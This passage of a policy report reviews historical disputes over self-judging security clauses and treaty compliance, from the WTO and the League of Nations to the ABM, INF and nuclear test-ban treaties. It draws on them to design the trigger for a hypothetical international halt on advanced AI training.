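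Russia won, and the WTO's members adopted the report three weeks later, but Russia had lost the argument that would have mattered most in later cases. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *WTO Issues Ruling in Russia* (2019), fairly called the standard "relatively lax", but a state can still fail it. In 2020 another panel applied it to Saudi Arabia, which had broken off relations with Qatar and declined to prosecute a pirate broadcaster that was copying a Qatari company's sports channels. The panel accepted that there was an emergency. It also accepted that Saudi Arabia could keep the Qatari company from hiring Saudi lawyers, because the government wanted to end all dealings with Qataris. But it saw no connection between that aim and the failure to prosecute the broadcaster.

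### The American objection

The United States thinks all these panels went too far. In its view, a WTO panel may only note that a member has invoked the security exception. In 2019, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills pointed out in *Landmark ruling on the WTO national security exception* that the United States and Saudi Arabia were both relying on this reading in disputes of their own.

The American argument has some support in the text. One can read the opening sentence and the list as a single description of the action that the member "considers necessary", so that the member's judgment covers both. The ICJ treated the GATT wording as different in kind from the 1956 treaty's. One can also argue on practical grounds that three trade specialists in Geneva lack a government's access to intelligence and will not bear the consequences if they underestimate a threat.

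But paragraph 222 of the Nicaragua judgment only contrasts treaty text that includes the word "considers" with text that omits it. It does not explain how much of Article XXI the word governs, since the Court was not applying that article. If the American reading is right, a member could place a tariff on shoes and call the shoe market an emergency. The drafters worried about this. During the 1947 negotiations, an American delegate said the exception should not be so tight that it prevented real security measures, nor so broad that countries could use it for commercial purposes.

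In December 2022 panels ruled against the United States in five disputes. China, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye had challenged American tariffs on steel and aluminium, which the United States justified partly by the world's excess capacity to make the metals. The panels held that this excess capacity was not an emergency in international relations. Later that month, another panel considered an American requirement to label goods from Hong Kong as made in China. It acknowledged American concerns about human rights in Hong Kong, but found that relations had not broken down enough to count as an emergency, since much trade and cooperation continued.

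The United States rejected the reports and said it would not remove the measures as a result. It appealed in January 2023. The WTO's appeal court had no members left to hear the case, so the appeal kept the reports from becoming binding. When China challenged new American tariffs in 2025, the United States again replied that WTO dispute settlement could not review matters of national security.

The dispute remains unresolved in 2026. The panels have consistently claimed some power of review, and the United States, the member with the largest economy, denies that they have any. The WTO's members could adopt an interpretation of the clause by a three-quarters majority, but they have not done so. The dispute matters for AI even without a halt treaty. In December 2022 China complained about American export controls on advanced chips, and the United States again denied that a panel had any power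 of review. There has been no ruling on that complaint.

### A ladder of wordings

A drafter can choose how much of a halt to leave to each government's judgment. The wordings below are invented but follow real models. They range from an objective condition to one that tries to exclude review completely.

| Wording in a halt treaty | Model | What a tribunal could review | What is left without a tribunal |
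|---|---|---|---|
| A Party suspends training "when a system passes the threshold" | "Necessary" in the 1956 treaty | Whether the system has passed | Each party decides at its own risk, and a mistaken party is in breach |
| A Party may license training "for purposes of safety research", on conditions it thinks fit | Whaling convention | Whether the training reasonably serves its stated aims, but not every condition | Others can compare the training with its aims, if they can see both |
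| "In an international emergency", a Party may take measures it "considers necessary" | Article XXI of GATT | Whether there is an emergency, and whether the measure plausibly relates to a security interest | Others can dispute the emergency, but hardly the necessity |
| A Party may refuse an inspection "if it considers" that its security would suffer, "and shall give reasons" | Djibouti and France's 1986 convention | Whether the reasons are genuine and of the right kind | Others can test the reasons, and can object if there are none |
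| A Party may withdraw "if it decides" that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests | Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty | Notice, the statement of events and possibly good faith | Others can see the notice and the statement |
| A Party suspends training "as determined by that Party, without review" | Reservations of France and the United States | Very little, unless the tribunal finds the clause void | Others can protest, but will struggle to show a breach |

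In every entry in the last column, no one can overrule the government concerned. Even without a tribunal, the treaty's wording affects what other governments may lawfully do. If the condition is objective and Beijing gets it wrong, Beijing has breached the treaty and Washington can take countermeasures. If the treaty makes Beijing's determination the trigger, an honest mistake is not a breach, and an American countermeasure would itself be unlawful. Washington would have to show that Beijing had acted in bad faith, which is much harder to establish from outside than a test score.

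Governments may still insist on self-judging wording somewhere in a halt treaty, as they often do where national security is involved. This wording does less damage in a withdrawal clause with a notice period than in the trigger, because a government that withdraws has to announce it, and the others then have three months to respond. With a self-judging trigger, a government can simply never determine that the threshold has been passed, and it doesn't have to announce anything.

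## What happened when every state had to judge the same trigger for itself?

Even an objective trigger has no effect if governments will not say that it has occurred. The League of Nations, the predecessor of the UN, had such a trigger between the two world wars. Its founding treaty, the Covenant, required all members to cut off trade with any member that went to war in breach of the treaty, but each had to decide for itself whether this had happened. They applied the rule in earnest only once, against Italy in 1935. Almost every government agreed that Italy had broken the Covenant, but Italian troops still entered the Ethiopian capital, Addis Ababa, seven months later.

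### Article 16 and the missing judge

The Covenant restricted war without banning it outright. In Articles 12, 13 and 15, members promised to take any dispute likely to lead to a rupture to arbitrators, a court or the League's Council, and not to go to war until three months after the result. If a member went to war in breach of these promises, Article 16 deemed it "ipso facto" (by that very fact) to have committed an act of war against all the others. The other members promised to end all trade and financial relations with it immediately, and to stop dealings between their nationals and its own. The Council could make only recommendations about military force.

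The duty was not automatic, despite the words "ipso facto". The Swedish government, for example, had to conclude that fighting in Africa was a war and that it broke the Covenant before customs officers in Stockholm would turn away Italian lemons. *Proposed Amendments to the Covenant of the League of Nations*, a comment on changes discussed in 1921, pointed out that Article 16 still took no account of the Permanent Court of International Justice.

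The Assembly, in which every member had a vote, took up the question in October 1921. The United States had stayed out of the League, and members worried that a boycott would mostly hand their trade to American firms. In resolutions of 4 October, the Assembly said that each member had a duty to decide for itself whether a breach had occurred. It added that members could not neglect their duties under Article 16 without breaking the treaty. Together, these statements come close to what Gross later called auto-interpretation.

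The Assembly also proposed amendments that would have moved part of the judging to the Council. The US State Department's annotated edition, *The Covenant of the League of Nations (Art. 1 to 26)*, reproduces them. The Council would only "give an opinion" on whether a breach had taken place, without counting the votes of the accused state or its victim. It would then recommend a date for starting economic pressure, and it could let particular members start later. Too few members ratified the amendments, so the resolutions remained the working guidance.

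In 1924 the Assembly tried another method, the Geneva Protocol. Its aim, which Miller quotes in *The Geneva Protocol*, was to make states secure through the peaceful settlement of all disputes and the "effective condemnation of aggressive war". The protocol would have replaced much of the judging with presumptions. If fighting broke out, a state that had refused peaceful settlement or defied its outcome would have been presumed the aggressor unless the Council unanimously decided otherwise. Disagreement in the Council would have counted against the accused state instead of protecting it. Britain rejected the protocol in 1925, and it never came into force.

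### A finding in eight days

Ethiopia and Italy, both League members, had been in dispute since December 1934, when their troops clashed at the wells of Walwal. Arbitrators held neither government responsible for the clash. On 3 October 1935 Italian troops crossed the River Mareb into Ethiopia, and two days later the Council asked a committee of six members, including Britain and France, to establish what had happened.

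*Documents Relating to the Italo-Ethiopian Conflict* (Canada, Secretary of State for External Affairs, 1936) reprints the committee's report. The six governments asked whether a state of war existed and, if so, whether Italy had gone to war in disregard of the Covenant. They relied almost entirely on Italian announcements for the facts. Italy's High Commissioner had told the inhabitants of Eritrea that he had ordered his troops across the Mareb, which a 1900 treaty had made the frontier. Official telegrams from Asmara described the bombing of Adowa and Adigrat.

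The law was nearly as simple. Italy attacked before the Council had received the draft of its report on the dispute, so the three-month waiting period could not have ended. The committee did not need to decide who owned Walwal or who had fired first there. Italy said it was defending its colonies against Ethiopian aggression and mobilisation. The committee replied that security measures a state takes on its own territory do not free another state from the Covenant.

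It also wrote that once a member invokes Article 16, each of the others is "bound to consider the circumstances of the particular case". The Council kept closely to this on 7 October. Its president asked the members one by one whether they agreed with the report. All thirteen governments outside the dispute agreed, and so did Ethiopia. The Italian delegate, Baron Aloisi, had received the report that morning and wanted another day to consult Rome, but the president refused to wait. He then recorded that fourteen members considered that a war had begun in disregard of Article 12. He did not present this as a decision of the Council. He read out the 1921 sentence about duties that members cannot neglect, but left out the one before it, under which each member had to decide for itself.

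The Assembly met two days later. Its president said that he needed "the assent of each Government individually" and would not hold a vote. Governments that disagreed could say so, and he would take silence as agreement. Aloisi objected to this, with some reason. Of the 54 governments represented, 50 concurred. Italy, Austria and Hungary dissented, and on 11 October Albania refused to endorse sanctions.

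The count probably overstates how much judging the states did. Hungary's delegate said his government had not had time to examine the facts and documents with the necessary care, and it is unlikely that all 50 of the other governments had. They had a short report from six governments, and silence counted as agreement with it.

The dissenters other than Italy did not really dispute the finding either. Austria cited its gratitude to Italy for helping to protect its independence, and the danger that sanctions posed to weak economies. Hungary feared losing one of its few export markets. Albania had a treaty of alliance with Italy and objected only to the sanctions. Since Article 16 attached sanctions to the finding, a government that could not afford them had a motive to withhold the finding too. An AI halt would strengthen this motive, because a government that found the threshold had been crossed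 at home would have to stop its own companies.

Switzerland agreed with the finding by staying silent, then limited its response. Its delegate, Motta, said that the duty to join economic sanctions was not absolute, and that Switzerland would judge any dangers to its neutrality "in the full exercise of our sovereignty". Switzerland later banned arms exports to Ethiopia as well as to Italy.

### Sanctions without oil

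Article 16 called for an end to all trade with Italy, but the members did much less. A committee representing nearly all of them made five proposals between 11 and 19 October, and each government then reported what it had done.

The first banned arms sales to Italy and lifted existing restrictions on sales to Ethiopia. The second stopped loans and credits to the Italian government and Italian companies. The third banned imports of Italian goods, except gold and silver, even under existing contracts. The fourth stopped exports to Italy of transport animals, rubber, aluminium, iron ore, scrap iron, tin and some metals used in alloys. Under the fifth, members would help one another with the losses, for example by buying more from countries that could no longer sell to Italy. The trade bans took effect on 18 November.

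The list omitted oil, coal and steel. In minutes published by Canada's Secretary of State for External Affairs, the Spanish delegate, Cantos, complained that his country had to stop selling iron ore to Italy while anyone could still sell it finished steel. His French colleague Coulondre accepted the logic but said extending the ban was not practical. League members did not control enough of the world's steel, oil or copper, so Italy would buy from non-members. Banning ore at least forced Italy to pay more for its steel.

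On 2 November the Canadian delegate, Riddell, proposed adding oil, coal, iron and steel. Four days later the committee accepted the proposal in principle, to take effect once the conditions for an effective embargo existed, which depended mainly on the United States. The Belgian delegate, Suetens, had already warned that Italy would use the delay to build up stocks. In December the Canadian government announced that Riddell had spoken only for himself.

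American oil was one of several obstacles to an embargo. Mussolini had let other governments know that he would treat an oil embargo as an act of war, and the British navy would have had to do most of the fighting. France wanted Italy as an ally against Germany. In December the British and French foreign ministers, Hoare and Laval, offered Italy large parts of Ethiopia in return for peace, but a public outcry in Britain ended the plan. In February 1936 the League's experts estimated that an oil embargo would become effective in three to three and a half months if every member joined and the United States kept its exports to their earlier level. Governments were still discussing the embargo in March, when Germany sent troops into the Rhineland and diverted their attention.

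League members took eight days to find that Italy had broken the Covenant. Their delegates then argued for about four months over an oil embargo, and the minutes of those debates do not show them reopening the question of the breach. They never imposed the embargo. Italian troops took Addis Ababa on 5 May 1936, and according to the US State Department, the remaining sanctions ended on 15 July.

### The guarantors of the Rhineland

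The new worry concerned the Locarno treaty of 1925, in which Germany, France and Belgium accepted their common borders and confirmed that the Rhineland, in western Germany, would stay free of troops. Britain and Italy guaranteed the arrangement.

Article 4 provided two ways to trigger the guarantee. Normally, a party that alleged a breach would take it to the League's Council, and the guarantors had to help the injured state once the Council found that a breach had occurred. If the violation was flagrant, a guarantor had to help as soon as it was satisfied that the violation was an unprovoked act of aggression and that immediate action was necessary. The Council would still examine the matter afterwards, and the parties promised to follow its recommendations if all its members apart from those fighting agreed. This design was sensible because a guarantor could respond to an invasion without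 waiting for the Council to meet, but its own judgment would not be final.

German troops openly marched into the Rhineland on 7 March 1936. Hitler announced the move and said that France had already broken the Locarno treaty by making a pact with the Soviet Union. France was willing to let the Permanent Court decide whether the pact broke the treaty, but Germany was not.

Neither guarantor acted against Germany. Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, told the House of Commons on 9 March that he saw no reason to suppose the German action implied a threat of hostilities. His assessment mattered because Article 4 required aggression and urgency as well as a breach. Italy, which was still under sanctions, did not want to punish Germany for the benefit of France and Britain. France could have acted alone, but its generals thought it would have to mobilise first, and the government went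 to the Council instead.

On 19 March the Council found that Germany had broken the demilitarisation rule, with only Germany voting against. Britain then agreed to general staff talks with France and Belgium, but nobody tried to remove the German troops.

Eden's reading of Article 4 was arguable and perhaps correct, since the troops had not attacked anyone. But within twelve days the agreed body had issued a finding, which under the normal procedure was enough to require the guarantors' help. They gave very little, and their reluctance to risk a war explains this better than any doubt about the treaty.

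### Other breaches

The League had other chances to use Article 16. In February 1933 the Assembly found against Japan over its seizure of Manchuria, with only Japan voting against. Members agreed not to recognise the regime Japan had set up there, but they avoided saying that Japan had resorted to war, so Article 16 did not apply. In the war between Bolivia and Paraguay over the Chaco region, Bolivia accepted the Assembly's recommendations in December 1934 and Paraguay rejected them. Bolivia's delegate later told the Assembly that Article 16 should have applied to Paraguay from then on. Aloisi raised both cases in 1935 and asked the self-serving but fair question of why nobody had talked of sanctions then.

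When the Soviet Union attacked Finland on 30 November 1939, the League took two weeks to find that the Soviet Union had breached Article 12 and to expel it. Expulsion required very little of the other members, and they did not use Article 16 to cut off trade with the Soviet Union.

All this fits the idea that governments will agree on a breach more readily when agreeing requires little of them, but it can't establish it. There are only a handful of cases, all within one decade and one organisation, and the world's largest economy was not a member. It is also hard to identify cases where the threat of sanctions worked. In October 1925 Greek troops entered Bulgaria after a border incident, and Greece withdrew them when the Council told it to. The threat of sanctions may have helped, but nobody had to apply them, so the episode is little evidence of how members would have judged a breach.

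The evidence against Italy was also unusually good. Italy published its own war bulletins, and the legal test depended mainly on a date. Fifty governments assessing an AI developer's secret test results might reach several different answers, especially if the developer's government called the tests unreliable. The Ethiopian case suggests that states can judge separately and still agree when the facts are public and a few states write a common report, but it doesn't show what happens when the facts are disputed.

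### Self-defence and the last word

Aloisi also drew an argument in 1935 from the Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928. Its parties renounced war as an instrument of national policy and promised to settle their disputes peacefully. The text did not mention self-defence, and several governments asked how the pact would affect it. Frank Kellogg, the American secretary of state, replied in a note of June 1928 that every nation remained free to defend its territory. Each nation "alone is competent to decide" whether circumstances required war in self-defence, he wrote, and the world would applaud if it had a good case. Britain added that it kept its freedom of action in certain regions it did not name.

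Aloisi told the Assembly that these notes let every state decide at its own discretion when to defend itself, and he read the British reservation aloud. But Kellogg's formula did not prevent other states from forming their own view. The other members had a duty under Article 16 if Italy had gone to war in breach of the Covenant, so they had to decide whether it had. Italy's opinion of its own conduct did not bind them, and they rejected it.

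German defendants made the same argument after the Second World War at the International Military Tribunal at Nuremberg, which the victorious Allies had set up. They said that Germany had invaded Norway in April 1940 to prevent a British landing. They argued that, under the reservations to the Kellogg–Briand Pact, only Germany could decide whether the invasion was necessary, and that its decision was conclusive.

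The tribunal rejected this in its judgment of 1946. It said that whether a state claiming self-defence has really acted defensively "must ultimately be subject to investigation and adjudication" if international law is ever to be enforced. Lauterpacht had made essentially the same objection in 1933. Because this review comes only "ultimately", the state under threat still makes the first decision. A government that resumed AI training because it believed a rival was about to break a halt could make a similar claim of necessity, and others would have to judge it afterwards.

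The judges then tested the German claim against the German navy's own records, which showed that its planners had not thought a British landing was imminent when they prepared the invasion. The tribunal could read those records because the Allies had captured them, and it could try the defendants because Germany had surrendered. It ruled more than six years after the invasion.

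## What happened when arms-control partners disagreed about the words or the facts?

A government that suspects a breach of an arms-control treaty can rarely read the other side's records, as the Nuremberg judges could. It usually has only satellite photographs, intercepted signals and whatever the other side chooses to show. The main nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow set up joint commissions rather than a judge. The two governments could discuss a suspected breach there but could decide nothing unless both agreed. Disputes over missile defences and medium-range missiles went to such commissions. A third dispute, over very small nuclear tests, involves a technical agency with monitoring stations around the world.

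### The commission on missile defence

In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up nationwide defences against each other's long-range missiles. Each would monitor the other mainly by satellite. Article XIII, which Russian Life (2012) reprints, created a Standing Consultative Commission to consider compliance questions. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Anti Ballistic Missile Treaty* (2017), each country sent a commissioner, an executive officer and a delegation, and the commission could not impose sanctions.

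The commission could settle the meaning of words when both governments wanted it to. The treaty banned testing ordinary air-defence equipment "in an ABM mode" without defining the phrase, and in 1978 the commission adopted an agreed statement on what the phrase covered. The Federation of American Scientists' *Standing Consultative Commission* reproduces the text. The statement was an authentic interpretation, made by the two countries whose equipment it restricted.

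### The "broad interpretation" of 1985

In March 1983 President Reagan announced the research programme that became the Strategic Defense Initiative, which aimed to stop nuclear missiles in flight. Some of its ideas, such as lasers in orbit, would eventually need testing in space. Article V of the ABM Treaty committed each party "not to develop, test, or deploy" missile defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land (The Christian Science Monitor, *ABM Treaty excerpts*).

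On 6 October 1985 the national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on television that the ABM Treaty allowed the development and testing of defences that used new physical principles. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, supplied the argument. Article II defined an ABM system as one that counters strategic missiles, "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. If that list is complete, Article V applies only to the technology of 1972, and a laser is not an ABM system. New technology would then come only under Agreed Statement D, a note attached to the treaty, which required the two sides to discuss limits if systems "based on other physical principles" were created in the future. Nobody can create a system without developing and testing it, so the statement seemed to permit testing and to require agreement only before deployment.

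On the older, narrow reading, the word "currently" shows that the list only described the equipment of the day. The treaty covers a system because of what it is for, so Article V bans space-based laser defences as well as space-based interceptors. Agreed Statement D still has a purpose on this reading, because the treaty allowed some fixed land-based defences and the statement kept the parties from deploying new kinds of these without an agreement.

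The narrow reading is better. The broad reading would have let a country test a laser defence in orbit but not a far less capable rocket, which makes little sense in a treaty meant to prevent nationwide defences. The administration's own arms-control reports to Congress had also applied Article V to lasers. But the wording left some room for argument, and both sides turned to the negotiating record.

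That record was clear about launchers and radars that were not fixed in place. In January 1972 the American delegation asked whether the Soviet side shared its view that the treaty ruled them out, and in April the Soviet delegation replied that there was a "general common understanding", according to statements reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists. The exchanges on future technology were less clear, and many were still secret in 1985. Sofaer argued that Soviet negotiators had never clearly accepted a ban. Gerard Smith, who had led the American delegation, and John Rhinelander, its legal adviser, maintained that they had. Paul Nitze, another member, supported Sofaer, so members of the same delegation disagreed about what the two countries had agreed to.

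Eight days after McFarlane's announcement, Secretary of State George Shultz offered a compromise. He called the broad reading fully justified but said the programme would keep to the narrow one. Marshal Akhromeyev, the chief of the Soviet general staff, wrote in Pravda that Article V banned the work whatever technology it used. His article weakened Sofaer's case, which rested partly on the claim that Moscow had never bound itself to the narrow reading. The commission could not resolve the disagreement, because it could not adopt a reading without US agreement.

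The more effective resistance came from the US Senate, which must consent to treaties. Sam Nunn, the chairman of its Armed Services Committee, studied the secret negotiating record and gave three speeches in March 1987. He concluded that the broad reading contradicted what the Nixon administration had told senators in 1972 and how both countries had behaved since. He found some ambiguities in the record, but not enough to overturn the narrow reading. Congress then limited spending on missile-defence tests to a list that fitted the narrow reading. In May 1988, the Senate approved another missile treaty on the condition that the United States interpret it as the president and the Senate had both understood it at the time.

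Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, left the matter open at their December 1987 summit. They promised to observe the ABM Treaty "as signed in 1972" while doing the testing it permitted, and each could interpret those words in his own way. In July 1993 the Clinton administration told the Senate that it accepted the narrow reading. The United States had not run its test programme on the broad reading during the almost eight years of the dispute.

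The main check on the American reading was therefore domestic. Congress had a record of what the government had promised, and it controlled the funding. China's legislature is not independent of the government to a comparable degree, so a halt treaty that relied on this kind of check would probably restrain the United States more than China.

The case also matters for how a halt treaty should define what it covers. If the definition lists today's training methods, a government could argue that it doesn't include a new one. A definition based on purpose or effect would include the new method, though governments could still argue about what the purpose was.

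The commission did more useful work later, when both governments wanted an answer. In September 1997 the United States and four former Soviet republics issued documents there on how to distinguish strategic defences from defences against shorter-range missiles. The Arms Control Association's *New START II and ABM Documents* collects them. The documents never came into force. On 13 December 2001 President George W. Bush gave notice that the United States was leaving the treaty, and it left six months later, according to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*.

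### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

During the argument about space lasers, the two governments also disagreed about the purpose of a Soviet radar. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only along a country's borders and facing outward. A radar in that position does little to help defend the interior, according to a commentary on the website of Fredsakademiet, a Danish peace archive. Large radars take years to build, so one in the wrong place could be an early sign that a country was preparing a nationwide defence.

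In the summer of 1983, American satellites photographed a very large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. It stood about 750 kilometres from the nearest border and faced northeast, across thousands of kilometres of Soviet territory. Moscow said it was for tracking satellites, a use the treaty allowed anywhere. Washington replied that the radar looked like Soviet early-warning radars elsewhere and that it faced a poor direction for watching space. Both governments accepted the rule and could see the same building, but the radar had not yet been switched on.

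The Reagan administration raised the radar in the commission and told Congress in January 1984 that it was "almost certainly" a violation. A year later, the administration called it a violation without qualification. Such assessments have continued since, and *Russian Arms Control Compliance* (Ford 2020) reviews 35 years of them from inside the State Department.

The Soviet Union charged in turn that the United States was violating the treaty by modernising early-warning radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England, neither of which is on the edge of American territory. The United States answered that radars already stood at both sites when the treaty was signed, so the rule about future radars did not apply. The Soviet Union thought the new equipment amounted to new radars. It offered to stop work at Krasnoyarsk if the United States gave up its modernisation, but the United States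 refused.

In September 1987 the Soviet government let three members of Congress walk through the radar and take photographs. They found it well short of completion. Their visit could not settle what the radar would do once it was finished, and the administration did not change its finding. Construction stopped soon afterwards. The American delegation to the treaty's 1988 review was instructed to get the Soviet Union to dismantle this radar and others at Gomel, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988, Volume XLIV, Part 1*. The review ended without agreement.

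In September 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told his American counterpart that the Soviet Union would dismantle the radar. The next month, a little over six years after the satellites had found it, he told the Soviet parliament that the radar had violated the treaty. Gorbachev wanted a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, and the United States had refused to conclude one while the radar stood. No new evidence about the radar had forced the admission.

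Shevardnadze also said that the leadership had needed four years to learn the truth about the radar. If so, some of the Soviet officials who defended it abroad may have believed what they were saying. An AI company might similarly withhold its worst test results from its own government. That government would then deny in good faith that the threshold had been passed, and other governments could not tell its denial from a lie.

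### A missile that Russia said could fly 480 kilometres

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whether or not they carried nuclear warheads. The two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under it by 1991. Each country could inspect the other's bases and factories, but only for the treaty's first 13 years, so inspections ended in May 2001.

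The United States told Moscow in 2013 that it was worried about a new Russian cruise missile. In July 2014 the State Department announced that Russia had violated the treaty. It did not publicly name the missile, and Russia said it did not know which one the Americans meant. According to later State Department reports, American officials had given Russia the names of the companies involved, the designation of the launcher vehicle, and the coordinates of the tests. In late 2017 the United States publicly disclosed the missile's Russian designation, 9M729. Russia then acknowledged that it had such a missile but denied that its range violated the treaty.

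Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, explained the American finding in November 2018. He said Russia had first tested the missile from a fixed launcher to distances well over 500 kilometres, then tested the same missile from a mobile launcher to distances below 500 kilometres. The treaty allowed countries to test sea- and air-launched missiles from fixed launchers on land, and it did not limit missiles with ranges under 500 kilometres, so each kind of test could look lawful on its own. If Coats was right that both involved the same missile, they were steps towards a banned weapon.

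An AI developer could divide its testing in a similar way. Under the invented halt clause, it might test a model with tools on short tasks and without tools on long ones, so that no single test showed the complete system had passed the threshold. A treaty could require tests of the strongest available combination, but the developer would still know more than anyone else about which combination that was.

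In January 2019 Russian officers showed foreign military attachés and journalists the missile's launch canister and a launcher near Moscow. They said its maximum range was 480 kilometres, ten less than an older missile's, because it carried a heavier warhead. The United States and most of its allies stayed away. The treaty measured a cruise missile's range by how far it could fly until its fuel ran out, which nobody can determine by looking at a canister. The display was a gesture of openness, but poor evidence of the missile's range. The American evidence was probably better, but Washington kept much of it secret to protect its sources, so outsiders could not check it.

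At their summit in July 2018, NATO leaders called a Russian violation "the most plausible assessment" if Russia gave no credible answer. In December, NATO's foreign ministers concluded that the missile violated the treaty, more than four years after the American finding.

### Launchers, targets and drones

Russia also accused the United States of breaking the treaty. Its main complaint was about a missile-defence base in Romania, which began operating in 2016, and a similar one planned for Poland. Both used a version of the Mark 41 launcher, from which American warships fire Tomahawk cruise missiles. The treaty banned land-based missiles of that kind and their launchers. Washington replied that the version on land lacked the software and equipment to fire Tomahawks and had only launched defensive interceptors, which the treaty permitted.

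Russia made two other charges that depended mostly on definitions. The treaty defined a cruise missile as an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle that stays up by aerodynamic lift for most of its flight. Russia argued that an armed drone fits this definition, and the United States answered that a drone is not a missile because it comes back. The United States also used rockets that flew like banned missiles as practice targets for its defences. Russia objected, and the United States replied that the treaty had separate rules for such rockets.

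The complaint about the launcher was the strongest, because no Russian inspector could confirm what the equipment in Romania could fire. On 18 August 2019, sixteen days after the treaty ended, the United States fired a Tomahawk from a Mark 41 launcher on an island off California. Russia said this proved its point. The Pentagon said the launcher was not the version in Romania. The test showed that the United States could build a land version quickly, but not that it had done so while the treaty was in force.

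The treaty's joint body, the Special Verification Commission, did little to settle the disagreement. It was supposed to resolve questions about compliance and could meet whenever either side asked. It met in November 2016, for the first time in 13 years, and again in December 2017. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine took part. Each side presented its accusations, and neither changed its view.

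On 2 February 2019 the United States suspended its obligations and gave the six months' notice that the treaty required for withdrawal. Russia did the same with its obligations in response, and the treaty ended on 2 August, about six years after American officials first raised concerns about the missile. The American under secretary of state for arms control gives the official reason in *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (DiNanno, 2026), saying that Russian violations had created "an intolerable disadvantage". He adds that American missiles of the range the treaty had banned are now close to deployment.

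In October 2020 President Putin proposed that each side inspect the other's disputed weapons. Such inspections might well have helped in 2014, but by 2020 there was no longer a treaty whose limits inspectors could check.

### What does "zero yield" mean?

In a nuclear explosion, splitting atoms release neutrons that split more atoms, and the chain reaction grows. A reaction is supercritical when each round is bigger than the last, and subcritical when it dies out. Weapons laboratories can learn from subcritical experiments, which use conventional explosives to compress a little plutonium without starting a growing chain reaction.

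The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion", according to the text in the CTBTO's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2022). The CTBTO is the Vienna organisation that runs the treaty's monitoring network. The treaty does not define an explosion, and Article I does not contain the words "zero yield". During the negotiations, several nuclear powers wanted to keep very small tests but disagreed about how small. In 1995 and 1996 they accepted a complete ban instead.

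The name "zero yield" is slightly misleading, because even a subcritical experiment releases a tiny amount of nuclear energy. Liang (2026) writes in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* that the negotiators meant to ban any explosion that produces a self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction, however small. Subcritical experiments are therefore lawful. In June 2019, a group of eminent persons that advises the CTBTO declared that all the signatories share the zero-yield understanding (CTBTO, 2019).

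In its report on 2020, the U.S. State Department said that Russian experiments had created nuclear yield and were "not consistent with the U.S. 'zero-yield' standard", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*. The year before, the department had questioned whether Russia and China were keeping to that standard, according to the Association's *U.S. Makes Noncompliance Charges*.

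The phrase "U.S. standard" doesn't settle whether this dispute is about the facts or about the word "explosion." Russia might accept the American definition and secretly break it. Or Russian officials might privately think that a chain reaction producing less energy than a firecracker isn't an explosion. Some American critics of the treaty have long suspected this, because the text doesn't define the word. In public, Russia and China deny the charges and do not claim a right to small tests, so there is little evidence that they define the word differently. Deep Cuts' *Preserving the Test Moratorium* (2026) describes Russia's own suspicions. All three countries have worried for years that one of the others was conducting tests too small to detect.

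Suspicions of this kind have been wrong before. In August 1997 American officials asked Russia about a tremor near its Arctic test site at Novaya Zemlya. Further analysis showed that it was under the Kara Sea, about 130 kilometres from the site, and in November the US government accepted that it had not been a nuclear test. The mistake could be corrected because the tremor was large enough for several stations to record.

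### Violations and concerns

The U.S. Department of State's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) uses "violation" when the department has determined that a state broke a binding agreement, and "compliance concern" when it has reason to suspect a breach but is unsure about the law or the facts. For political commitments that are not legally binding, it uses "adherence" instead of "compliance". This is a sensible practice for a state that judges compliance on its own, because other governments can tell how sure it claims to be.

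The test-ban treaty is not in force because nine of the 44 states that must ratify it have not done so. The United States and China have signed without ratifying, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023 (KRDO). All three have promised not to test, but these promises are political commitments. As signatories, the United States and China also have a general legal duty not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose before it takes effect.

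The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, one of the older testing treaties in force between the United States and Russia, caps underground tests at 150 kilotons. Each country must also tell the other about the tests it plans. The State Department therefore argues that unannounced supercritical tests in Russia would raise a legal problem however far below the cap they were, because the United States could not use its right to verify them.

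In the April 2025 report, the department said it was "concerned" about Chinese and Russian adherence to their moratoria and identified no new issues. Ten months later, it made a much stronger claim.

### Two small tremors in June 2020

On 6 February 2026 DiNanno told the Conference on Disarmament, a UN-linked negotiating forum in Geneva, that China had conducted nuclear explosive tests, including one on 22 June 2020, and was preparing for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. He said China had hidden its tests by "decoupling", which means setting off the device in a large underground cavity so that less of the shock reaches the surrounding rock. According to Liang, this was the first time the United States had directly accused China of violating its obligations as a signatory.

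The CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd, answered the same day. JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026) quotes him as saying that his monitoring system had detected no event "consistent with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test explosion" on the date of the alleged test. On 17 February Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, gave the time of the alleged test as 9:18 Greenwich Mean Time and its magnitude as about 2.75. Floyd then said in a fuller statement (CTBTO, 2026) that the system had recorded two very small seismic events at that time, 12 seconds apart. The system can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and these events were far below that, so "with this data alone" nobody could assess their cause with confidence.

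Floyd's two statements are consistent, but one can see how they supported different accounts. Someone could quote only the first to say that the monitors had found nothing suspicious, or only the second to say that they had recorded a tremor exactly when Washington alleged a test.

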